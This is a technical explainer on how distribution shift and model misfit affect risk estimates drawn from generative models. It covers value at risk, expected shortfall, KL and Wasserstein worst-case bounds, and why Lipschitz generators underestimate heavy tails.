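# Distribution shift and the robustness of generative models used for risk estimation

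## What are generative models, risk estimates and distribution shifts?

A generative model learns a probability distribution from data and can draw new samples from it. Examples include a language model that writes text and a weather model that produces fifty possible versions of next week. Banks, weather services, hospitals and AI developers use such models to estimate risk by generating many possible outcomes and measuring how often, or how badly, things go wrong. The estimate is only useful if the generated outcomes follow the distribution that will hold when somebody acts on it. They can fail to do so because the model fits its data badly, or because the world has changed since the data were collected. Robustness here means that the risk estimate stays usable under such changes.

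The reference distribution, *P*, produced the training data. The deployment distribution, *Q*, holds where and when someone uses the risk estimate. A distribution shift is any difference between the two, and data are out-of-distribution if they are unlike anything *P* would normally produce. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026) base their tutorial, *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, on this distinction. They argue that, at best, historical data identify *P*, but the quality of a decision depends on *Q*.

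### How the model families learn and sample

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that all the families train a neural network on a finite set of examples to reduce some measure of distance between the model's distribution and the real one. The families differ in which measure they use and in how they turn randomness into data. Most transform a simple random source, called the base distribution, which is usually Gaussian (the bell curve). Starting from such a base can by itself make the model generate extreme values too rarely.

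Autoregressive models do without that transformation. They split an object into an ordered list of parts and learn the probability of each part given the parts before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Autoregressive models generate an example one part at a time, each given the parts before it. Large language models are of this kind, and their parts are tokens (words or fragments of words). Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the training examples. Because the model draws the parts in sequence, sampling takes more computation as the number of parts grows (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026, *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*).

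A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a data point into a distribution over codes, which are often much shorter than the data. The decoder turns a code back into data. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder's distributions for differing from the Gaussian base distribution. Sampling uses only the decoder, which receives a code drawn at random from the base distribution.

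Normalizing flows use a single invertible function *f* between data and base distribution. Since *f* has an inverse, the density of any data point follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_{\text{base}}(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much *f* stretches or squeezes volume around *x*. Training maximises the likelihood of the training data, and sampling applies the inverse of *f* to Gaussian noise. Because *f* is invertible, the code must have as many dimensions as the data. Diefenbacher and colleagues also note that smooth invertible maps blur sharp edges and leave some probability in the empty space between separate clusters.

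In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns noise into candidate samples while a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. The two networks train against each other until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. The procedure does not compute a density. GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces convincing samples from one part of the distribution and neglects the rest. This is a concern for risk estimation if the neglected part contains the disastrous outcomes.

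Diffusion models learn to remove noise. A fixed procedure adds Gaussian noise to a training example until only noise is left, and a network learns the direction towards more probable data at every noise level. Sampling starts from pure noise and applies the network many times. Flow matching is closely related. Its network outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which a point should move from noise to data, and sampling solves an ordinary differential equation to follow that path. Diefenbacher and colleagues rate these methods as the current state of the art for generating samples in physics, although sampling is slow.

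The last family comes mainly from weather forecasting. A network receives the recent weather and a vector of random numbers, and outputs one forecast. Repeating this with new random numbers produces an ensemble of forecasts. Training minimises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast distribution with what happened. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, FGN. It uses 32 random numbers per forecast step and combines four separately trained models, each of which supplied 14 of the 56 ensemble members in the paper's tests. FGN needs only one pass through the network per step, so a 15-day forecast takes an eighth of the time it takes with GenCast, an earlier diffusion model from the same company. These ensembles meet the definition of a generative model because they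 learn a distribution and draw samples from it, although *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) treats them as an alternative to generative models.

The same network architecture can be used with different families of generative model. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) trained one weather architecture as a diffusion model, as a CRPS ensemble and with stochastic interpolants, a method related to diffusion that starts from the current weather state instead of noise. All three versions forecast well. We can therefore learn little about two families by comparing models that also differ in architecture, size and data.

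An explicit likelihood is a way to compute the model's density at a given data point. Autoregressive models and normalizing flows compute this density exactly. VAEs and diffusion models usually train on a lower bound for it. Flow matching and, in principle, diffusion also allow an exact calculation, but both require integrating along the whole path from data to noise. GANs and CRPS ensembles provide only samples, not a density. *An Empirical Study of Generative Models as Input Models for Simulation* (Miao, Huang and Hu, 2025) compared flows, GANs, VAEs and diffusion models without using likelihood as a metric, because only the flows provided it.

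The lack of a likelihood matters less for risk estimation than it seems. A likelihood gives the density at one point, but a risk estimate needs the probability of a whole region, such as all losses above a limit. In high dimensions, the practical way to estimate this probability for any family of model is to draw samples and find the fraction that fall in the region.

### Exceedance probability, value at risk and expected shortfall

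Let *L* be a loss, with large values bad. It may be money, but it could equally be flood height or hours without power. The simplest risk figure is the exceedance probability, the chance that *L* passes a fixed threshold *u*:

$$p_u=\Pr(L>u)$$

Value at risk (VaR) turns the question round. It fixes a small probability α and asks for the loss that *L* exceeds with that probability:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)=\inf\{x:\Pr(L\le x)\ge 1-\alpha\}$$

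VaR is silent about how bad things get beyond that point. Expected shortfall (ES) averages over the worst fraction α of cases:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_t(L)\,dt$$

For a continuous loss, this equals the mean loss given that the loss is at least VaR. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* (2026), the international standard for bank capital, uses essentially the same wording. Conventions vary, which causes confusion. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) states the level as a number near 1, so its 99% VaR is the 1% VaR here. *Coherent estimation of risk measures* (Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues, 2025) uses profits instead of losses, which flips every sign.

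A plug-in estimate computes these figures from a model's samples as if the samples came from the real distribution. Suppose a model generates ten losses, in millions:

30, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

Two of the ten losses exceed 10, so the plug-in estimate of the exceedance probability at *u* = 10 is 20%. VaR at α = 20% is 8, the largest loss that remains after removing the worst 20% of the sample (30 and 12). ES at the same level is the average of the two removed losses, (30 + 12)/2 = 21.

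If the largest loss were 130 instead of 30, the exceedance probability and VaR would not change, but ES would rise to 71. A model that gets the frequency of bad outcomes right but their severity wrong can therefore produce a good VaR estimate and a useless ES estimate.

At α = 1%, the same ten losses give a VaR of 30 and an ES of 30, because the sample has no larger loss to average. Levels this low matter in practice, and Aichele and colleagues give 1% for VaR and 2.5% for ES as the key levels for banks' internal models. Under a normal distribution, VaR at 1% and ES at 2.5% are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean loss. When losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, ES at 2.5% exceeds VaR at 1% by more.

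Another defect of VaR is that combining positions can appear to create risk. Aichele and colleagues illustrate this with two positions observed over 100 periods. Each loses 100 once, in different periods, and nothing otherwise. The estimated 1% VaR is 0 for each position but 100 for a portfolio of both. With the standard plug-in estimate of ES, the figure for a portfolio never exceeds the sum of the figures for its positions.

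### Four kinds of shift

Most of the vocabulary for shifts comes from prediction, where a model receives inputs *x* (such as a patient's test results) and predicts an outcome *y* (whether the patient deteriorates). The same terms apply to generative models that produce outcomes under given conditions. Here, *p* denotes probabilities under the reference distribution and *q* denotes those under the deployment distribution. The formal definitions below follow *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

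The distribution of inputs can change while their relation to the outcome stays the same, so *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*) but *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*). Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, and clinical researchers call it case-mix shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not. Overall risk can still change a great deal if dangerous inputs become more common.

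Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how often each outcome occurs, *q*(*y*) ≠ *p*(*y*), while *q*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x* | *y*). *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* reports this shift in an existing dengue model applied to new patient groups. The model still separated dengue patients from others fairly well, but its predicted probabilities were consistently too high where dengue was rarer than in the training data and too low where it was more common. Correcting for prevalence fixed the probabilities in many of the pairs of datasets. However, the correction requires the prevalence in the new group, and the paper's attempts to infer it from the new data failed.

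Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so that *q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* | *x*). *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* considers a model trained on intensive-care records in Boston and then used at another hospital. If staff there intervene earlier, fewer patients in the same physiological state will deteriorate, and the model will overstate their risk. Examining the inputs alone cannot reveal this shift, because the patients look the same on arrival.

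Finally, deployment data can contain input values that were absent from the training data. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined supply-chain records from before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one group of tasks, six of the seven input features had no overlap between training and test data, as new products and trading parties entered the system. This is worse than an ordinary input shift because there is no longer a basis for assuming that the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the training data do not determine any such relation outside the range of the training inputs, so two models can agree on every training example and disagree completely outside that range.

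However, a value never seen in training can occur even when the distribution has not changed. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) focuses on extremes that come from the same distribution as the training data but lie beyond anything in the sample. Such events are bound to happen eventually. With 40 independent yearly maxima from an unchanging climate, the chance that next year sets a record is 1 in 41. Flexible models such as neural networks make almost no assumptions about the process behind the data, so they behave arbitrarily in regions without training data.

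Some models shift the distribution of their own inputs. A weather model that forecasts six hours at a time uses each forecast as the input for the next, and the distribution of these inputs differs slightly from that of the training data. Kossaifi and colleagues acknowledge that errors can compound this way, though their forecasts stayed stable for 60 steps, or 15 days.

### Three sources of error in a plug-in estimate

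Let *M* be the distribution that the model has learned, and write *r*(·) for the risk figure of interest under a given distribution. Someone draws *n* samples from *M* and computes the plug-in estimate *r̂ₙ*. What they want is *r*(*Q*). The gap splits into three parts:

$$\hat r_n-r(Q)=\underbrace{[\hat r_n-r(M)]}_{\text{too few samples}}+\underbrace{[r(M)-r(P)]}_{\text{badly fitted model}}+\underbrace{[r(P)-r(Q)]}_{\text{changed world}}$$

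Suppose the true chance of a dangerous loss was 2% when the data were collected and is 3% now, but the model has learned 1%. The standard error of an exceedance probability *p* estimated from *n* independent samples is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so 1,000 samples from the model give an estimate of about 1%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With 100,000 samples, the standard error falls to 0.03 points, but the estimate is still only a third of the true risk. A confidence interval computed from these samples alone would exclude the true risk even at a very high confidence level.

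As *n* grows, *r̂ₙ* converges to *r*(*M*), but the other two bracketed terms don't depend on *n*, so more samples reduce only the sampling error. This reduction matters for very rare events. If the model puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, a run of 1,000 samples contains no disaster about nine times in ten, and the plug-in estimate is then exactly zero. However, taking a hundred times as many samples reduces the sampling error only tenfold.

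Diefenbacher and colleagues use the same separation to measure the statistical value of a generated dataset as the number of real observations whose sampling error would equal the model's own remaining error. If a model trained on 1,000 observations scores 5,000 by this measure, it has amplified its data fivefold. Researchers have repeatedly observed such amplification on toy distributions and on realistic physics data. It occurs because a smooth network interpolates well between observations, but the network cannot supply features too rare or too fine to appear in the training data. Amplification also varies across regions of the data, so a gain in the middle of a distribution is not evidence of a gain in its tail, where values are rare and extreme.

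More training data, a better-suited model or better optimisation can fix a bad fit, but correcting for a distribution shift requires information about *Q*, which the training data do not contain. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a retailer who must order stock before knowing demand. If each missed sale costs nine times as much as each unsold item, the best order is the quantity that demand exceeds 10% of the time, which is the 10% VaR of demand. A retailer who computes this quantity perfectly from last year's distribution will still run out too often once demand has risen.

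Ordinary testing does not catch this either. Data held back from the training set come from *P*, so testing on them can reveal a bad fit but not a shift. Checks against real outcomes after deployment measure the combined error, and the errors from the bad fit and the shift can cancel out. In the invented case above, if the true risk had fallen to 1% instead of rising to 3%, the badly fitted model would have looked perfect.

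## How much can a shift change a risk estimate?

A shift that changes the probability of common outcomes only modestly can multiply the probability of a rare one. Suppose that losses in the training data follow a standard normal distribution and that a model has learned it perfectly. Its estimate of the probability of a loss above 3 is 0.00135, or 1 in 740. If the mean loss rises by half a standard deviation after training, the true probability becomes Pr(*Z* > 2.5) = 0.0062, or 1 in 161, and the model's estimate is too low by a factor of 4.6. The same shift raises the probability of a loss above zero from 50% to 69%, a factor of only 1.4.

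A change in spread can be harder to notice. If the mean stays at zero and the standard deviation grows by 20%, the threshold of 3 lies 2.5 new standard deviations from the mean, so the probability of exceeding it rises, again to 0.0062. The probability of a loss above zero does not change, and a check on average losses would not detect the shift.

Risk estimates in units of loss change less. Adding half a standard deviation to every loss raises VaR and ES by exactly that amount at every level, so the 1% VaR rises by about a fifth, from 2.33 to 2.83 standard deviations.

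### The worst case within a given distance

These examples assume a particular shift, but users rarely know which shift to expect. A more cautious approach is to choose a set of plausible distributions, called an ambiguity set, and compute the highest risk that any of them gives. The usual choice is every distribution within some distance of the reference distribution *P*. The most popular distance for this purpose is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

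$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\right]$$

This divergence is the average evidence per observation, on a logarithmic scale, that data from *Q* provide against *P*. At a divergence of 0.01, the evidence takes about 300 observations to reach odds of 20 to 1, even for someone who knows exactly which *Q* to test for. A shift of this size could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

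Let *a* be the probability of some event under *P*. The highest probability *b* that the event can have within a KL divergence of η solves

$$b\log\frac{b}{a}+(1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a}=\eta$$

The distribution that reaches this value multiplies the density by *b*/*a* where the event occurs and scales it down slightly everywhere else. The table compares this worst case with the half-standard-deviation shift.

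| Probability under *P* | After shifting a normal loss by half a standard deviation | Worst case within a KL divergence of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 57% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 0.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.23% |

In the worst case, the 50% event becomes 1.14 times as likely, the 0.1% event eight times as likely and the 0.001% event more than 200 times as likely. The shift in the mean has a KL divergence of 0.125, over twelve times the limit in the last column, yet it increases the probabilities of the two rarest events by less. The mean shift moves the whole distribution, whereas the worst case changes little except the probability of the event.

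For an expected loss, the worst case over a KL ball of radius η is

$$\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\eta}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda\eta+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{L/\lambda}\right]\right\}$$

The number λ is the extra expected loss required for each unit of divergence, and λη is the amount required for the whole allowance. The other term is a kind of average of *L* that gives large losses extra weight. It approaches the ordinary mean when λ is large and the largest possible loss when λ is small. Every λ gives a valid upper bound, and the infimum is the tightest.

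In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) derive the worst-case distribution for regular cases. Its density is that of *P* multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(*L*/λ), which gives more weight to larger losses. For a standard normal loss, the worst-case mean is √(2η). With η = 0.125, this mean is 0.5, and the worst-case distribution is the standard normal shifted up by half a standard deviation.

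The formula also extends to ES. ES at level α is the smallest value, over all *u*, of *u* + E[max(*L* − *u*, 0)]/α, so we can bound it by bounding the expected excess over each *u* and then minimising over *u*. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) covers a variant in which the shifted distribution must also have a prescribed mean. If the reference loss is exponential, the worst-case distribution has two exponential pieces, with different rates below and above the ES threshold.

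### Why the bound is infinite for heavy-tailed losses

The expectation of exp(*L*/λ) is finite only if large losses become rarer at least exponentially fast. Under a power law, in which the probability of a loss above *x* falls like a power of *x*, the exponential grows faster than the probability falls, so the expectation is infinite for every λ and the bound is infinite too. Breuer and Csiszár prove that the worst-case expected loss is itself infinite for every positive radius, so the infinite bound is correct. The same holds for lognormal losses, although all their moments are finite.

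For example, suppose the probability under *P* of a loss above *x* is *x*⁻³ for *x* ≥ 1, which gives a mean loss of 1.5. Losses above 100 million then have a probability of 10⁻²⁴. A shifted distribution that raises this probability to 1 in 10,000 has an expected loss above 10,000, yet its KL divergence from *P* is less than 0.005. The divergence stays small because it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an outcome becomes, which grows slowly, while the loss has no upper limit.

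Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, show that any KL ball around a power law, however small, contains distributions whose probability of exceeding *x* falls only about as fast as 1/(log *x*)². The worst-case expected shortfall can therefore be infinite, and they regard an analysis with that result as neither useful nor interesting. *What's in a ball?* (2015) likewise calls these infinite-mean alternatives implausible.

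Worst-case VaR stays finite. Within a KL divergence of 0.01 from the reference distribution, the worst-case 1% VaR equals the reference distribution's 0.16% VaR. This raises the 1% VaR from 2.33 to 2.95 for the standard normal, and from 4.6 to 8.6 for the power law above. A bank that switches from VaR to ES learns more about the severity of extreme losses, but it can no longer use a KL ball to bound its risk if those losses are heavy-tailed.

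Other divergences penalise large increases in likelihood more strongly. With the chi-squared divergence, which squares the likelihood ratio, the worst-case tail is still a power law but has half the exponent, according to *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021). Exceedance probabilities that fell like *x*⁻⁴ then fall like *x*⁻². This tail is much heavier, but the worst-case ES remains finite if the original exponent is above 2. Blanchet and Murthy propose a family of divergences with a parameter that lets an analyst choose how much heavier the worst-case tail may be.

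### Wasserstein balls measure how far outcomes move

The Wasserstein distance treats one distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into the other. The order-2 version is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance that the mass travels. Moving a little probability to an enormous loss adds almost nothing to the KL divergence, but it adds a lot to the Wasserstein distance because the mass has to travel so far. However, Wasserstein balls contain distributions with outcomes that are impossible under *P*, which KL balls exclude.

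Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, compares the two kinds of ball for tail risk. Within an order-2 Wasserstein distance of ε, the worst case leaves the bulk of the distribution alone and adds the same amount to every loss in the worst fraction α:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(Q)=\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(P)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

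The worst-case ES is finite whenever the original ES is finite, even for heavy-tailed losses, but the amount added grows quickly as α shrinks. For a standard normal loss and ε = 0.1, the 1% ES rises from 2.67 to 3.67, and the 0.01% ES rises from 3.96 to 13.96. Deo shows that the relative increase is larger for light tails than for heavy ones. To keep the increase in proportion to the original ES, the radius would have to shrink with α, at a rate suited to the tail.

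Exceedance probabilities can rise even more, because a small shift can move mass from just below a threshold to above it. For the normal loss, the half-standard-deviation shift raises the probability of a loss above 3 from 0.135% to 0.62%. In the smallest KL ball that includes this shift (radius 0.125), the worst-case probability is 4.8%. In the smallest order-2 Wasserstein ball that includes it (radius 0.5), the worst case is about 12%. A ball that includes one realistic shift also includes distributions tailored to a single threshold, which may never arise naturally.

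A worst-case estimate can still be useful when the reference model is badly wrong. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) considers an insurer's probability of ruin, using a convenient approximation based on Brownian motion as the reference model. In one example, the approximation greatly underestimated this probability, while the worst case over a Wasserstein ball was too high but of the right order of magnitude.

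### What theory guarantees for diffusion models

These worst cases start from a known reference distribution, but a diffusion model has to learn it from samples. In *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026) work out the best accuracy possible when a model must learn from samples and the distribution also shifts. They give an estimator *n* samples from *P* and compare its output with a deployment distribution *Q* that lies within an order-2 Wasserstein distance of ε from *P*. They first bound the error in the score, the direction that a diffusion model learns at each noise level, and then the error in the generated distribution.

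Their result for generation concerns slightly noisy data. Let *Qₜ* be the deployment distribution after noise has acted for a short time *t*, let *M* be the distribution that the estimator produces, and let *d* be the number of dimensions. For the best possible estimator, facing the worst *P* and *Q*, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,M)\;\asymp\;\frac{1}{n\,\tau^{d/2}}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau},\qquad \tau=e^t-1$$

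The symbol ≍ means equal up to constant factors, which depend on the dimension and the size of the region that contains the data. The first term is statistical and shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The second term comes from the shift. It does not depend on *n*, and it quadruples when the radius doubles. No estimator can avoid this term, because a single output cannot be close to every possible *Q*.

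If the reference data lie on a flat subspace with only *k* dimensions, where *k* is at least 2, then *k* replaces *d* in the statistical term. The contribution from the shift stays the same.

The theorem has several restrictions:

- The noise follows the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard choice that shrinks the data towards zero while adding Gaussian noise.
- The reference data lie within a bounded region, which excludes heavy-tailed distributions.
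- Some noise remains in the output, and the radius ε is at most √τ. As the noise vanishes, both terms grow without limit.
- Sampling follows the continuous process exactly, without the errors of a finite number of steps.

The estimator that achieves the optimal rate also differs from an ordinary trained network, because it computes the score of a mixture of the training points and one broad Gaussian. Luo and colleagues prove that a neural network can closely approximate this score, but not that training will find such a network. They illustrate the theory by shifting a distribution on four points in three dimensions in twelve directions. As the theorem predicts, more samples reduced the error until the shift term dominated.

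Score error does not directly measure the error in a risk estimate, because it is averaged over the deployment distribution, where a mistake in a region with a probability of 0.1% receives only a thousandth of the weight. The bound on generation is more useful because it uses the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, the same direction as in the KL ball. In the simulation's setting (*t* = 0.05), a shift of ε = 0.1 contributes about 0.2 to the upper bound, regardless of the number of samples. With a KL divergence of 0.2, an event to which the model assigns a probability of 0.1% could have a true probability of about 6%. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that VaR, ES or the probability of a rare event is accurate.

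### Reweighting when deployment data exist

Samples from the deployment distribution make it possible to correct for a particular shift instead of guarding against every shift of a given size. The simplest correction gives each reference sample a weight equal to the ratio of the two densities:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h(X)]=\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,h(X)],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

For an exceedance probability, *h* is 1 when the loss passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Analysts can estimate *w* by training a classifier to distinguish equal numbers of deployment and reference samples, then taking its odds that a point comes from deployment. If only the distribution of inputs has changed, this requires deployment inputs but not outcomes, which may take years to arrive. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has also changed, weights based on inputs alone don't correct the resulting error.

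In the half-standard-deviation example, the weight is *w*(*x*) = exp(0.5*x* − 0.125), so a loss of 3 gets a weight of about 4. The correction is exact on average, but it can only reweight losses that are in the sample. With 1,000 reference samples, there is a 26% chance that none exceeds 3, in which case the reweighted estimate is zero. With 1,000 samples taken directly from the deployment distribution, this chance would be 0.2%.

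A generative model can supply as many reference samples as needed, which solves the problem of small numbers, but the weights then multiply the model's own errors. If the model produces too few extreme losses, the corrected estimate will also be too low, unless the weights use the model's density instead of *P*'s.

Reweighting cannot account for cases that have zero probability under the reference distribution. The ratio is infinite for these cases, and no weighting of existing samples can represent new products or a previously unknown kind of failure. The supply-chain records from the Covid-19 pandemic, with their non-overlapping input features, are an example. KL balls have the same limitation because they only contain distributions that reweight *P*. Wen and Yang (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* that this restricts the search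 for worst cases when deployment brings outcomes that were impossible before.

A flow model can instead learn to move reference samples until they match deployment samples. Cheng and colleagues recommend this when the new regime looks like a deformation of the old one. Moving samples can produce values that the reference distribution never contained. But where there are no deployment samples to match, the result depends on how the network extrapolates.

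### Generating stressed distributions

When no deployment data exist, a generative model can construct an adverse distribution to plan against. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that starts with samples from a model of *P* and moves each sample *x* to a new point *y* that maximises

$$\ell(y)-\frac{1}{2\kappa}\lVert y-x\rVert^2$$

Here ℓ is the loss and κ controls how far samples may move. A flow-matching model then learns the path from the old points to the new ones, so it can generate more stressed samples without repeating the optimisation. If the loss is the first coordinate of *x*, every sample moves by κ in that direction. Setting κ = 0.5 for a standard Gaussian therefore reproduces the half-standard-deviation shift. An expert can inspect the stressed samples and may recognise that some of them are impossible, which a single worst-case number does not allow.

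Cheng and colleagues applied the method to portfolios of six exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds and gold. They trained a flow model on daily returns from 2023 and 2024, generated stressed returns with κ at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and chose a portfolio for each value. κ = 0.1 gave the best results both on later returns and on those same returns reduced by 0.1 percentage points a day. This is weak evidence for that value, because it was identified by comparing results on the test data, which came from one short period.

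Wen and Yang define the ambiguity set as every setting of the generative model's parameters for which the training loss on the reference data stays below a limit. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting a diffusion model to generate data that a forecaster predicts badly and retraining the forecaster on those data. If the diffusion model's training loss exceeds the limit, the algorithm increases the penalty for exceeding it.

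In the main experiment, the forecaster was trained on Californian electricity data from 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 datasets from other years or regions. The paper's method had an average squared error of 0.0163, compared with 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0288 for a method based on a KL ball and 0.0342 for one based on a Wasserstein ball. Adding data from a diffusion model to the training set gave 0.0271, so part of the gain may not require training against a worst case. These are average forecasting errors, so they are weak evidence about the tail.

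A limit on the training loss bounds the KL divergence from *P* to the generated distribution, the reverse of the direction in the KL ball. This bound allows new outcomes but does little to restrict them, which makes risk harder to estimate. Moving 1% of the probability anywhere, even to outcomes with unlimited losses, adds at most about 0.01 to the divergence. The network's structure and training keep the generated cases realistic, but neither guarantees anything about the severity of extremes.

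### Choosing the radius

All these methods need a radius, a number that sets how large a shift to allow. Breuer and Csiszár write that it "has to be chosen by hand". Statistical theory can give a radius large enough to cover sampling error, but that radius shrinks as the sample grows, even though the possible shift does not. Distances between data from past periods are more relevant, but they only cover changes like those that have already happened.

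Another option is to report the smallest shift that would change the decision. Suppose a model estimates the probability of a disaster at 0.1%, and a plan is acceptable as long as the true figure is at most 1%. The plan remains acceptable under every shift with a KL divergence of up to 0.014. Somebody still has to judge whether a larger shift is plausible, but they have a specific threshold to consider.

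The radius also cannot make up for a badly chosen centre. In one of Deo's examples, the true losses were heavy-tailed and the ball used the chi-squared divergence with a radius of 0.1. Around a reference distribution with the right kind of tail, the worst-case 1% ES was 1.9 times the true value. Around a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the true losses, it was only 0.3 times the true value. Deo's method, which estimates the tail from the largest observations and uses a divergence that excludes heavier tails, gave 1.1 times the true value. This method protects against errors in the fit, but not against the tail becoming heavier in the future.

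## Why do generative models misjudge rare events even without a shift?

A badly fitted model can be very wrong about rare events even if the world does not change after training. This is partly because of how most models turn noise into data and partly because of what training rewards.

### The Lipschitz limit

Most generators apply a neural network *G* to Gaussian noise. A network of linear layers and standard activation functions is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances by no more than a fixed factor *L*:

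$$\lVert G(z)-G(z')\rVert\le L\,\lVert z-z'\rVert$$

A large *L* tends to make training unstable, so developers often limit it. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) lists several ways to do so, such as clipping the network's parameters.

For a network with one Gaussian input *Z* and one output, the limit on the tail follows in three steps:

1. The output differs from *G*(0) by at most *L*|*Z*|.
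2. The output can therefore be more than *t* away from *G*(0) only if |*Z*| is greater than *t*/*L*.
3. The probability of such a large |*Z*| is at most 2exp(−*t*²/2*L*²).

With many inputs, this argument becomes weak because the typical length of the noise vector grows with the number of inputs. A theorem about Gaussian concentration gives the same bound for any number of inputs, with the median output *m* in place of *G*(0):

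$$\Pr\big(|G(Z)-m|>t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2L^2}\right)$$

At *t* = 10 and *L* = 1, the bound is 3.9 × 10⁻²². A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution, puts a probability of 0.0021, or 1 in 470, on values more than 10 from its centre. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the t distribution has a standard deviation of √3 and a map with *L* = 1 cannot produce a standard deviation above 1. But with *L* = √3 the bound is still only 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 18,000 times smaller than the t distribution's probability.

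A larger *L* only moves the problem to larger losses. The bound falls faster than any power of *t*, while the tail of this t distribution falls like *t*⁻³, so for every *L* there is a loss beyond which the model's probability is too low.

*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proved the general result for normalizing flows, that a Lipschitz map of a light-tailed input always has a light-tailed output. The paper calls *X* heavy-tailed if E[exp(λ*X*)] is infinite for every λ > 0, a common definition that *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) also uses. This is the same condition that made the worst-case expected loss over a KL ball infinite. The theorem does not apply to some popular flows as written, because their formulas contain an exponential. However, the exponential made training on heavy-tailed data unstable, and the theorem does apply to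 implementations that replace it with a bounded function.

### GANs, VAEs and diffusion models

The argument does not require an invertible map, so it applies to the generator of a GAN. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, also prove that the output's tail falls at least exponentially fast for a broad class of inputs that includes uniform noise, so using uniform noise does not avoid the problem.

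VAEs need a separate proof because the decoder usually outputs a mean and a standard deviation and samples from that Gaussian, and multiplying noise by a variable standard deviation is not a Lipschitz operation. Lafon, Naveau and Fablet (2023) show in *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* that the tail is still lighter than any power law if the decoder's networks are piecewise linear.

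For diffusion models, Tam and Dunson treat the starting noise and the noise added at every step as one long Gaussian vector. Each step is Lipschitz, so the whole chain is too, and its constant *L* can be as large as the product of the steps' constants. If each of 1,000 steps stretches distances by 1%, that product is about 21,000. The theorem still rules out heavy tails, but with such a large *L* the bound is too loose to constrain losses of a realistic size in practice.

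The starting distribution of a diffusion model causes another mismatch. Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, point out that heavy-tailed data remain heavy-tailed after any finite amount of Gaussian noise, but sampling starts from a pure Gaussian. Their bound on the final error includes the KL divergence from the noised data to the starting distribution. With a Gaussian start, this divergence is infinite if the data have infinite variance.

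Yu and Yu (2026), however, prove in *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* that Gaussian diffusion can converge to a heavy-tailed distribution as the training sample grows. They measure the error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This result is compatible with the Lipschitz limit, because a light-tailed model can match almost all of a heavy-tailed distribution's probability and still be wrong far out in the tails.

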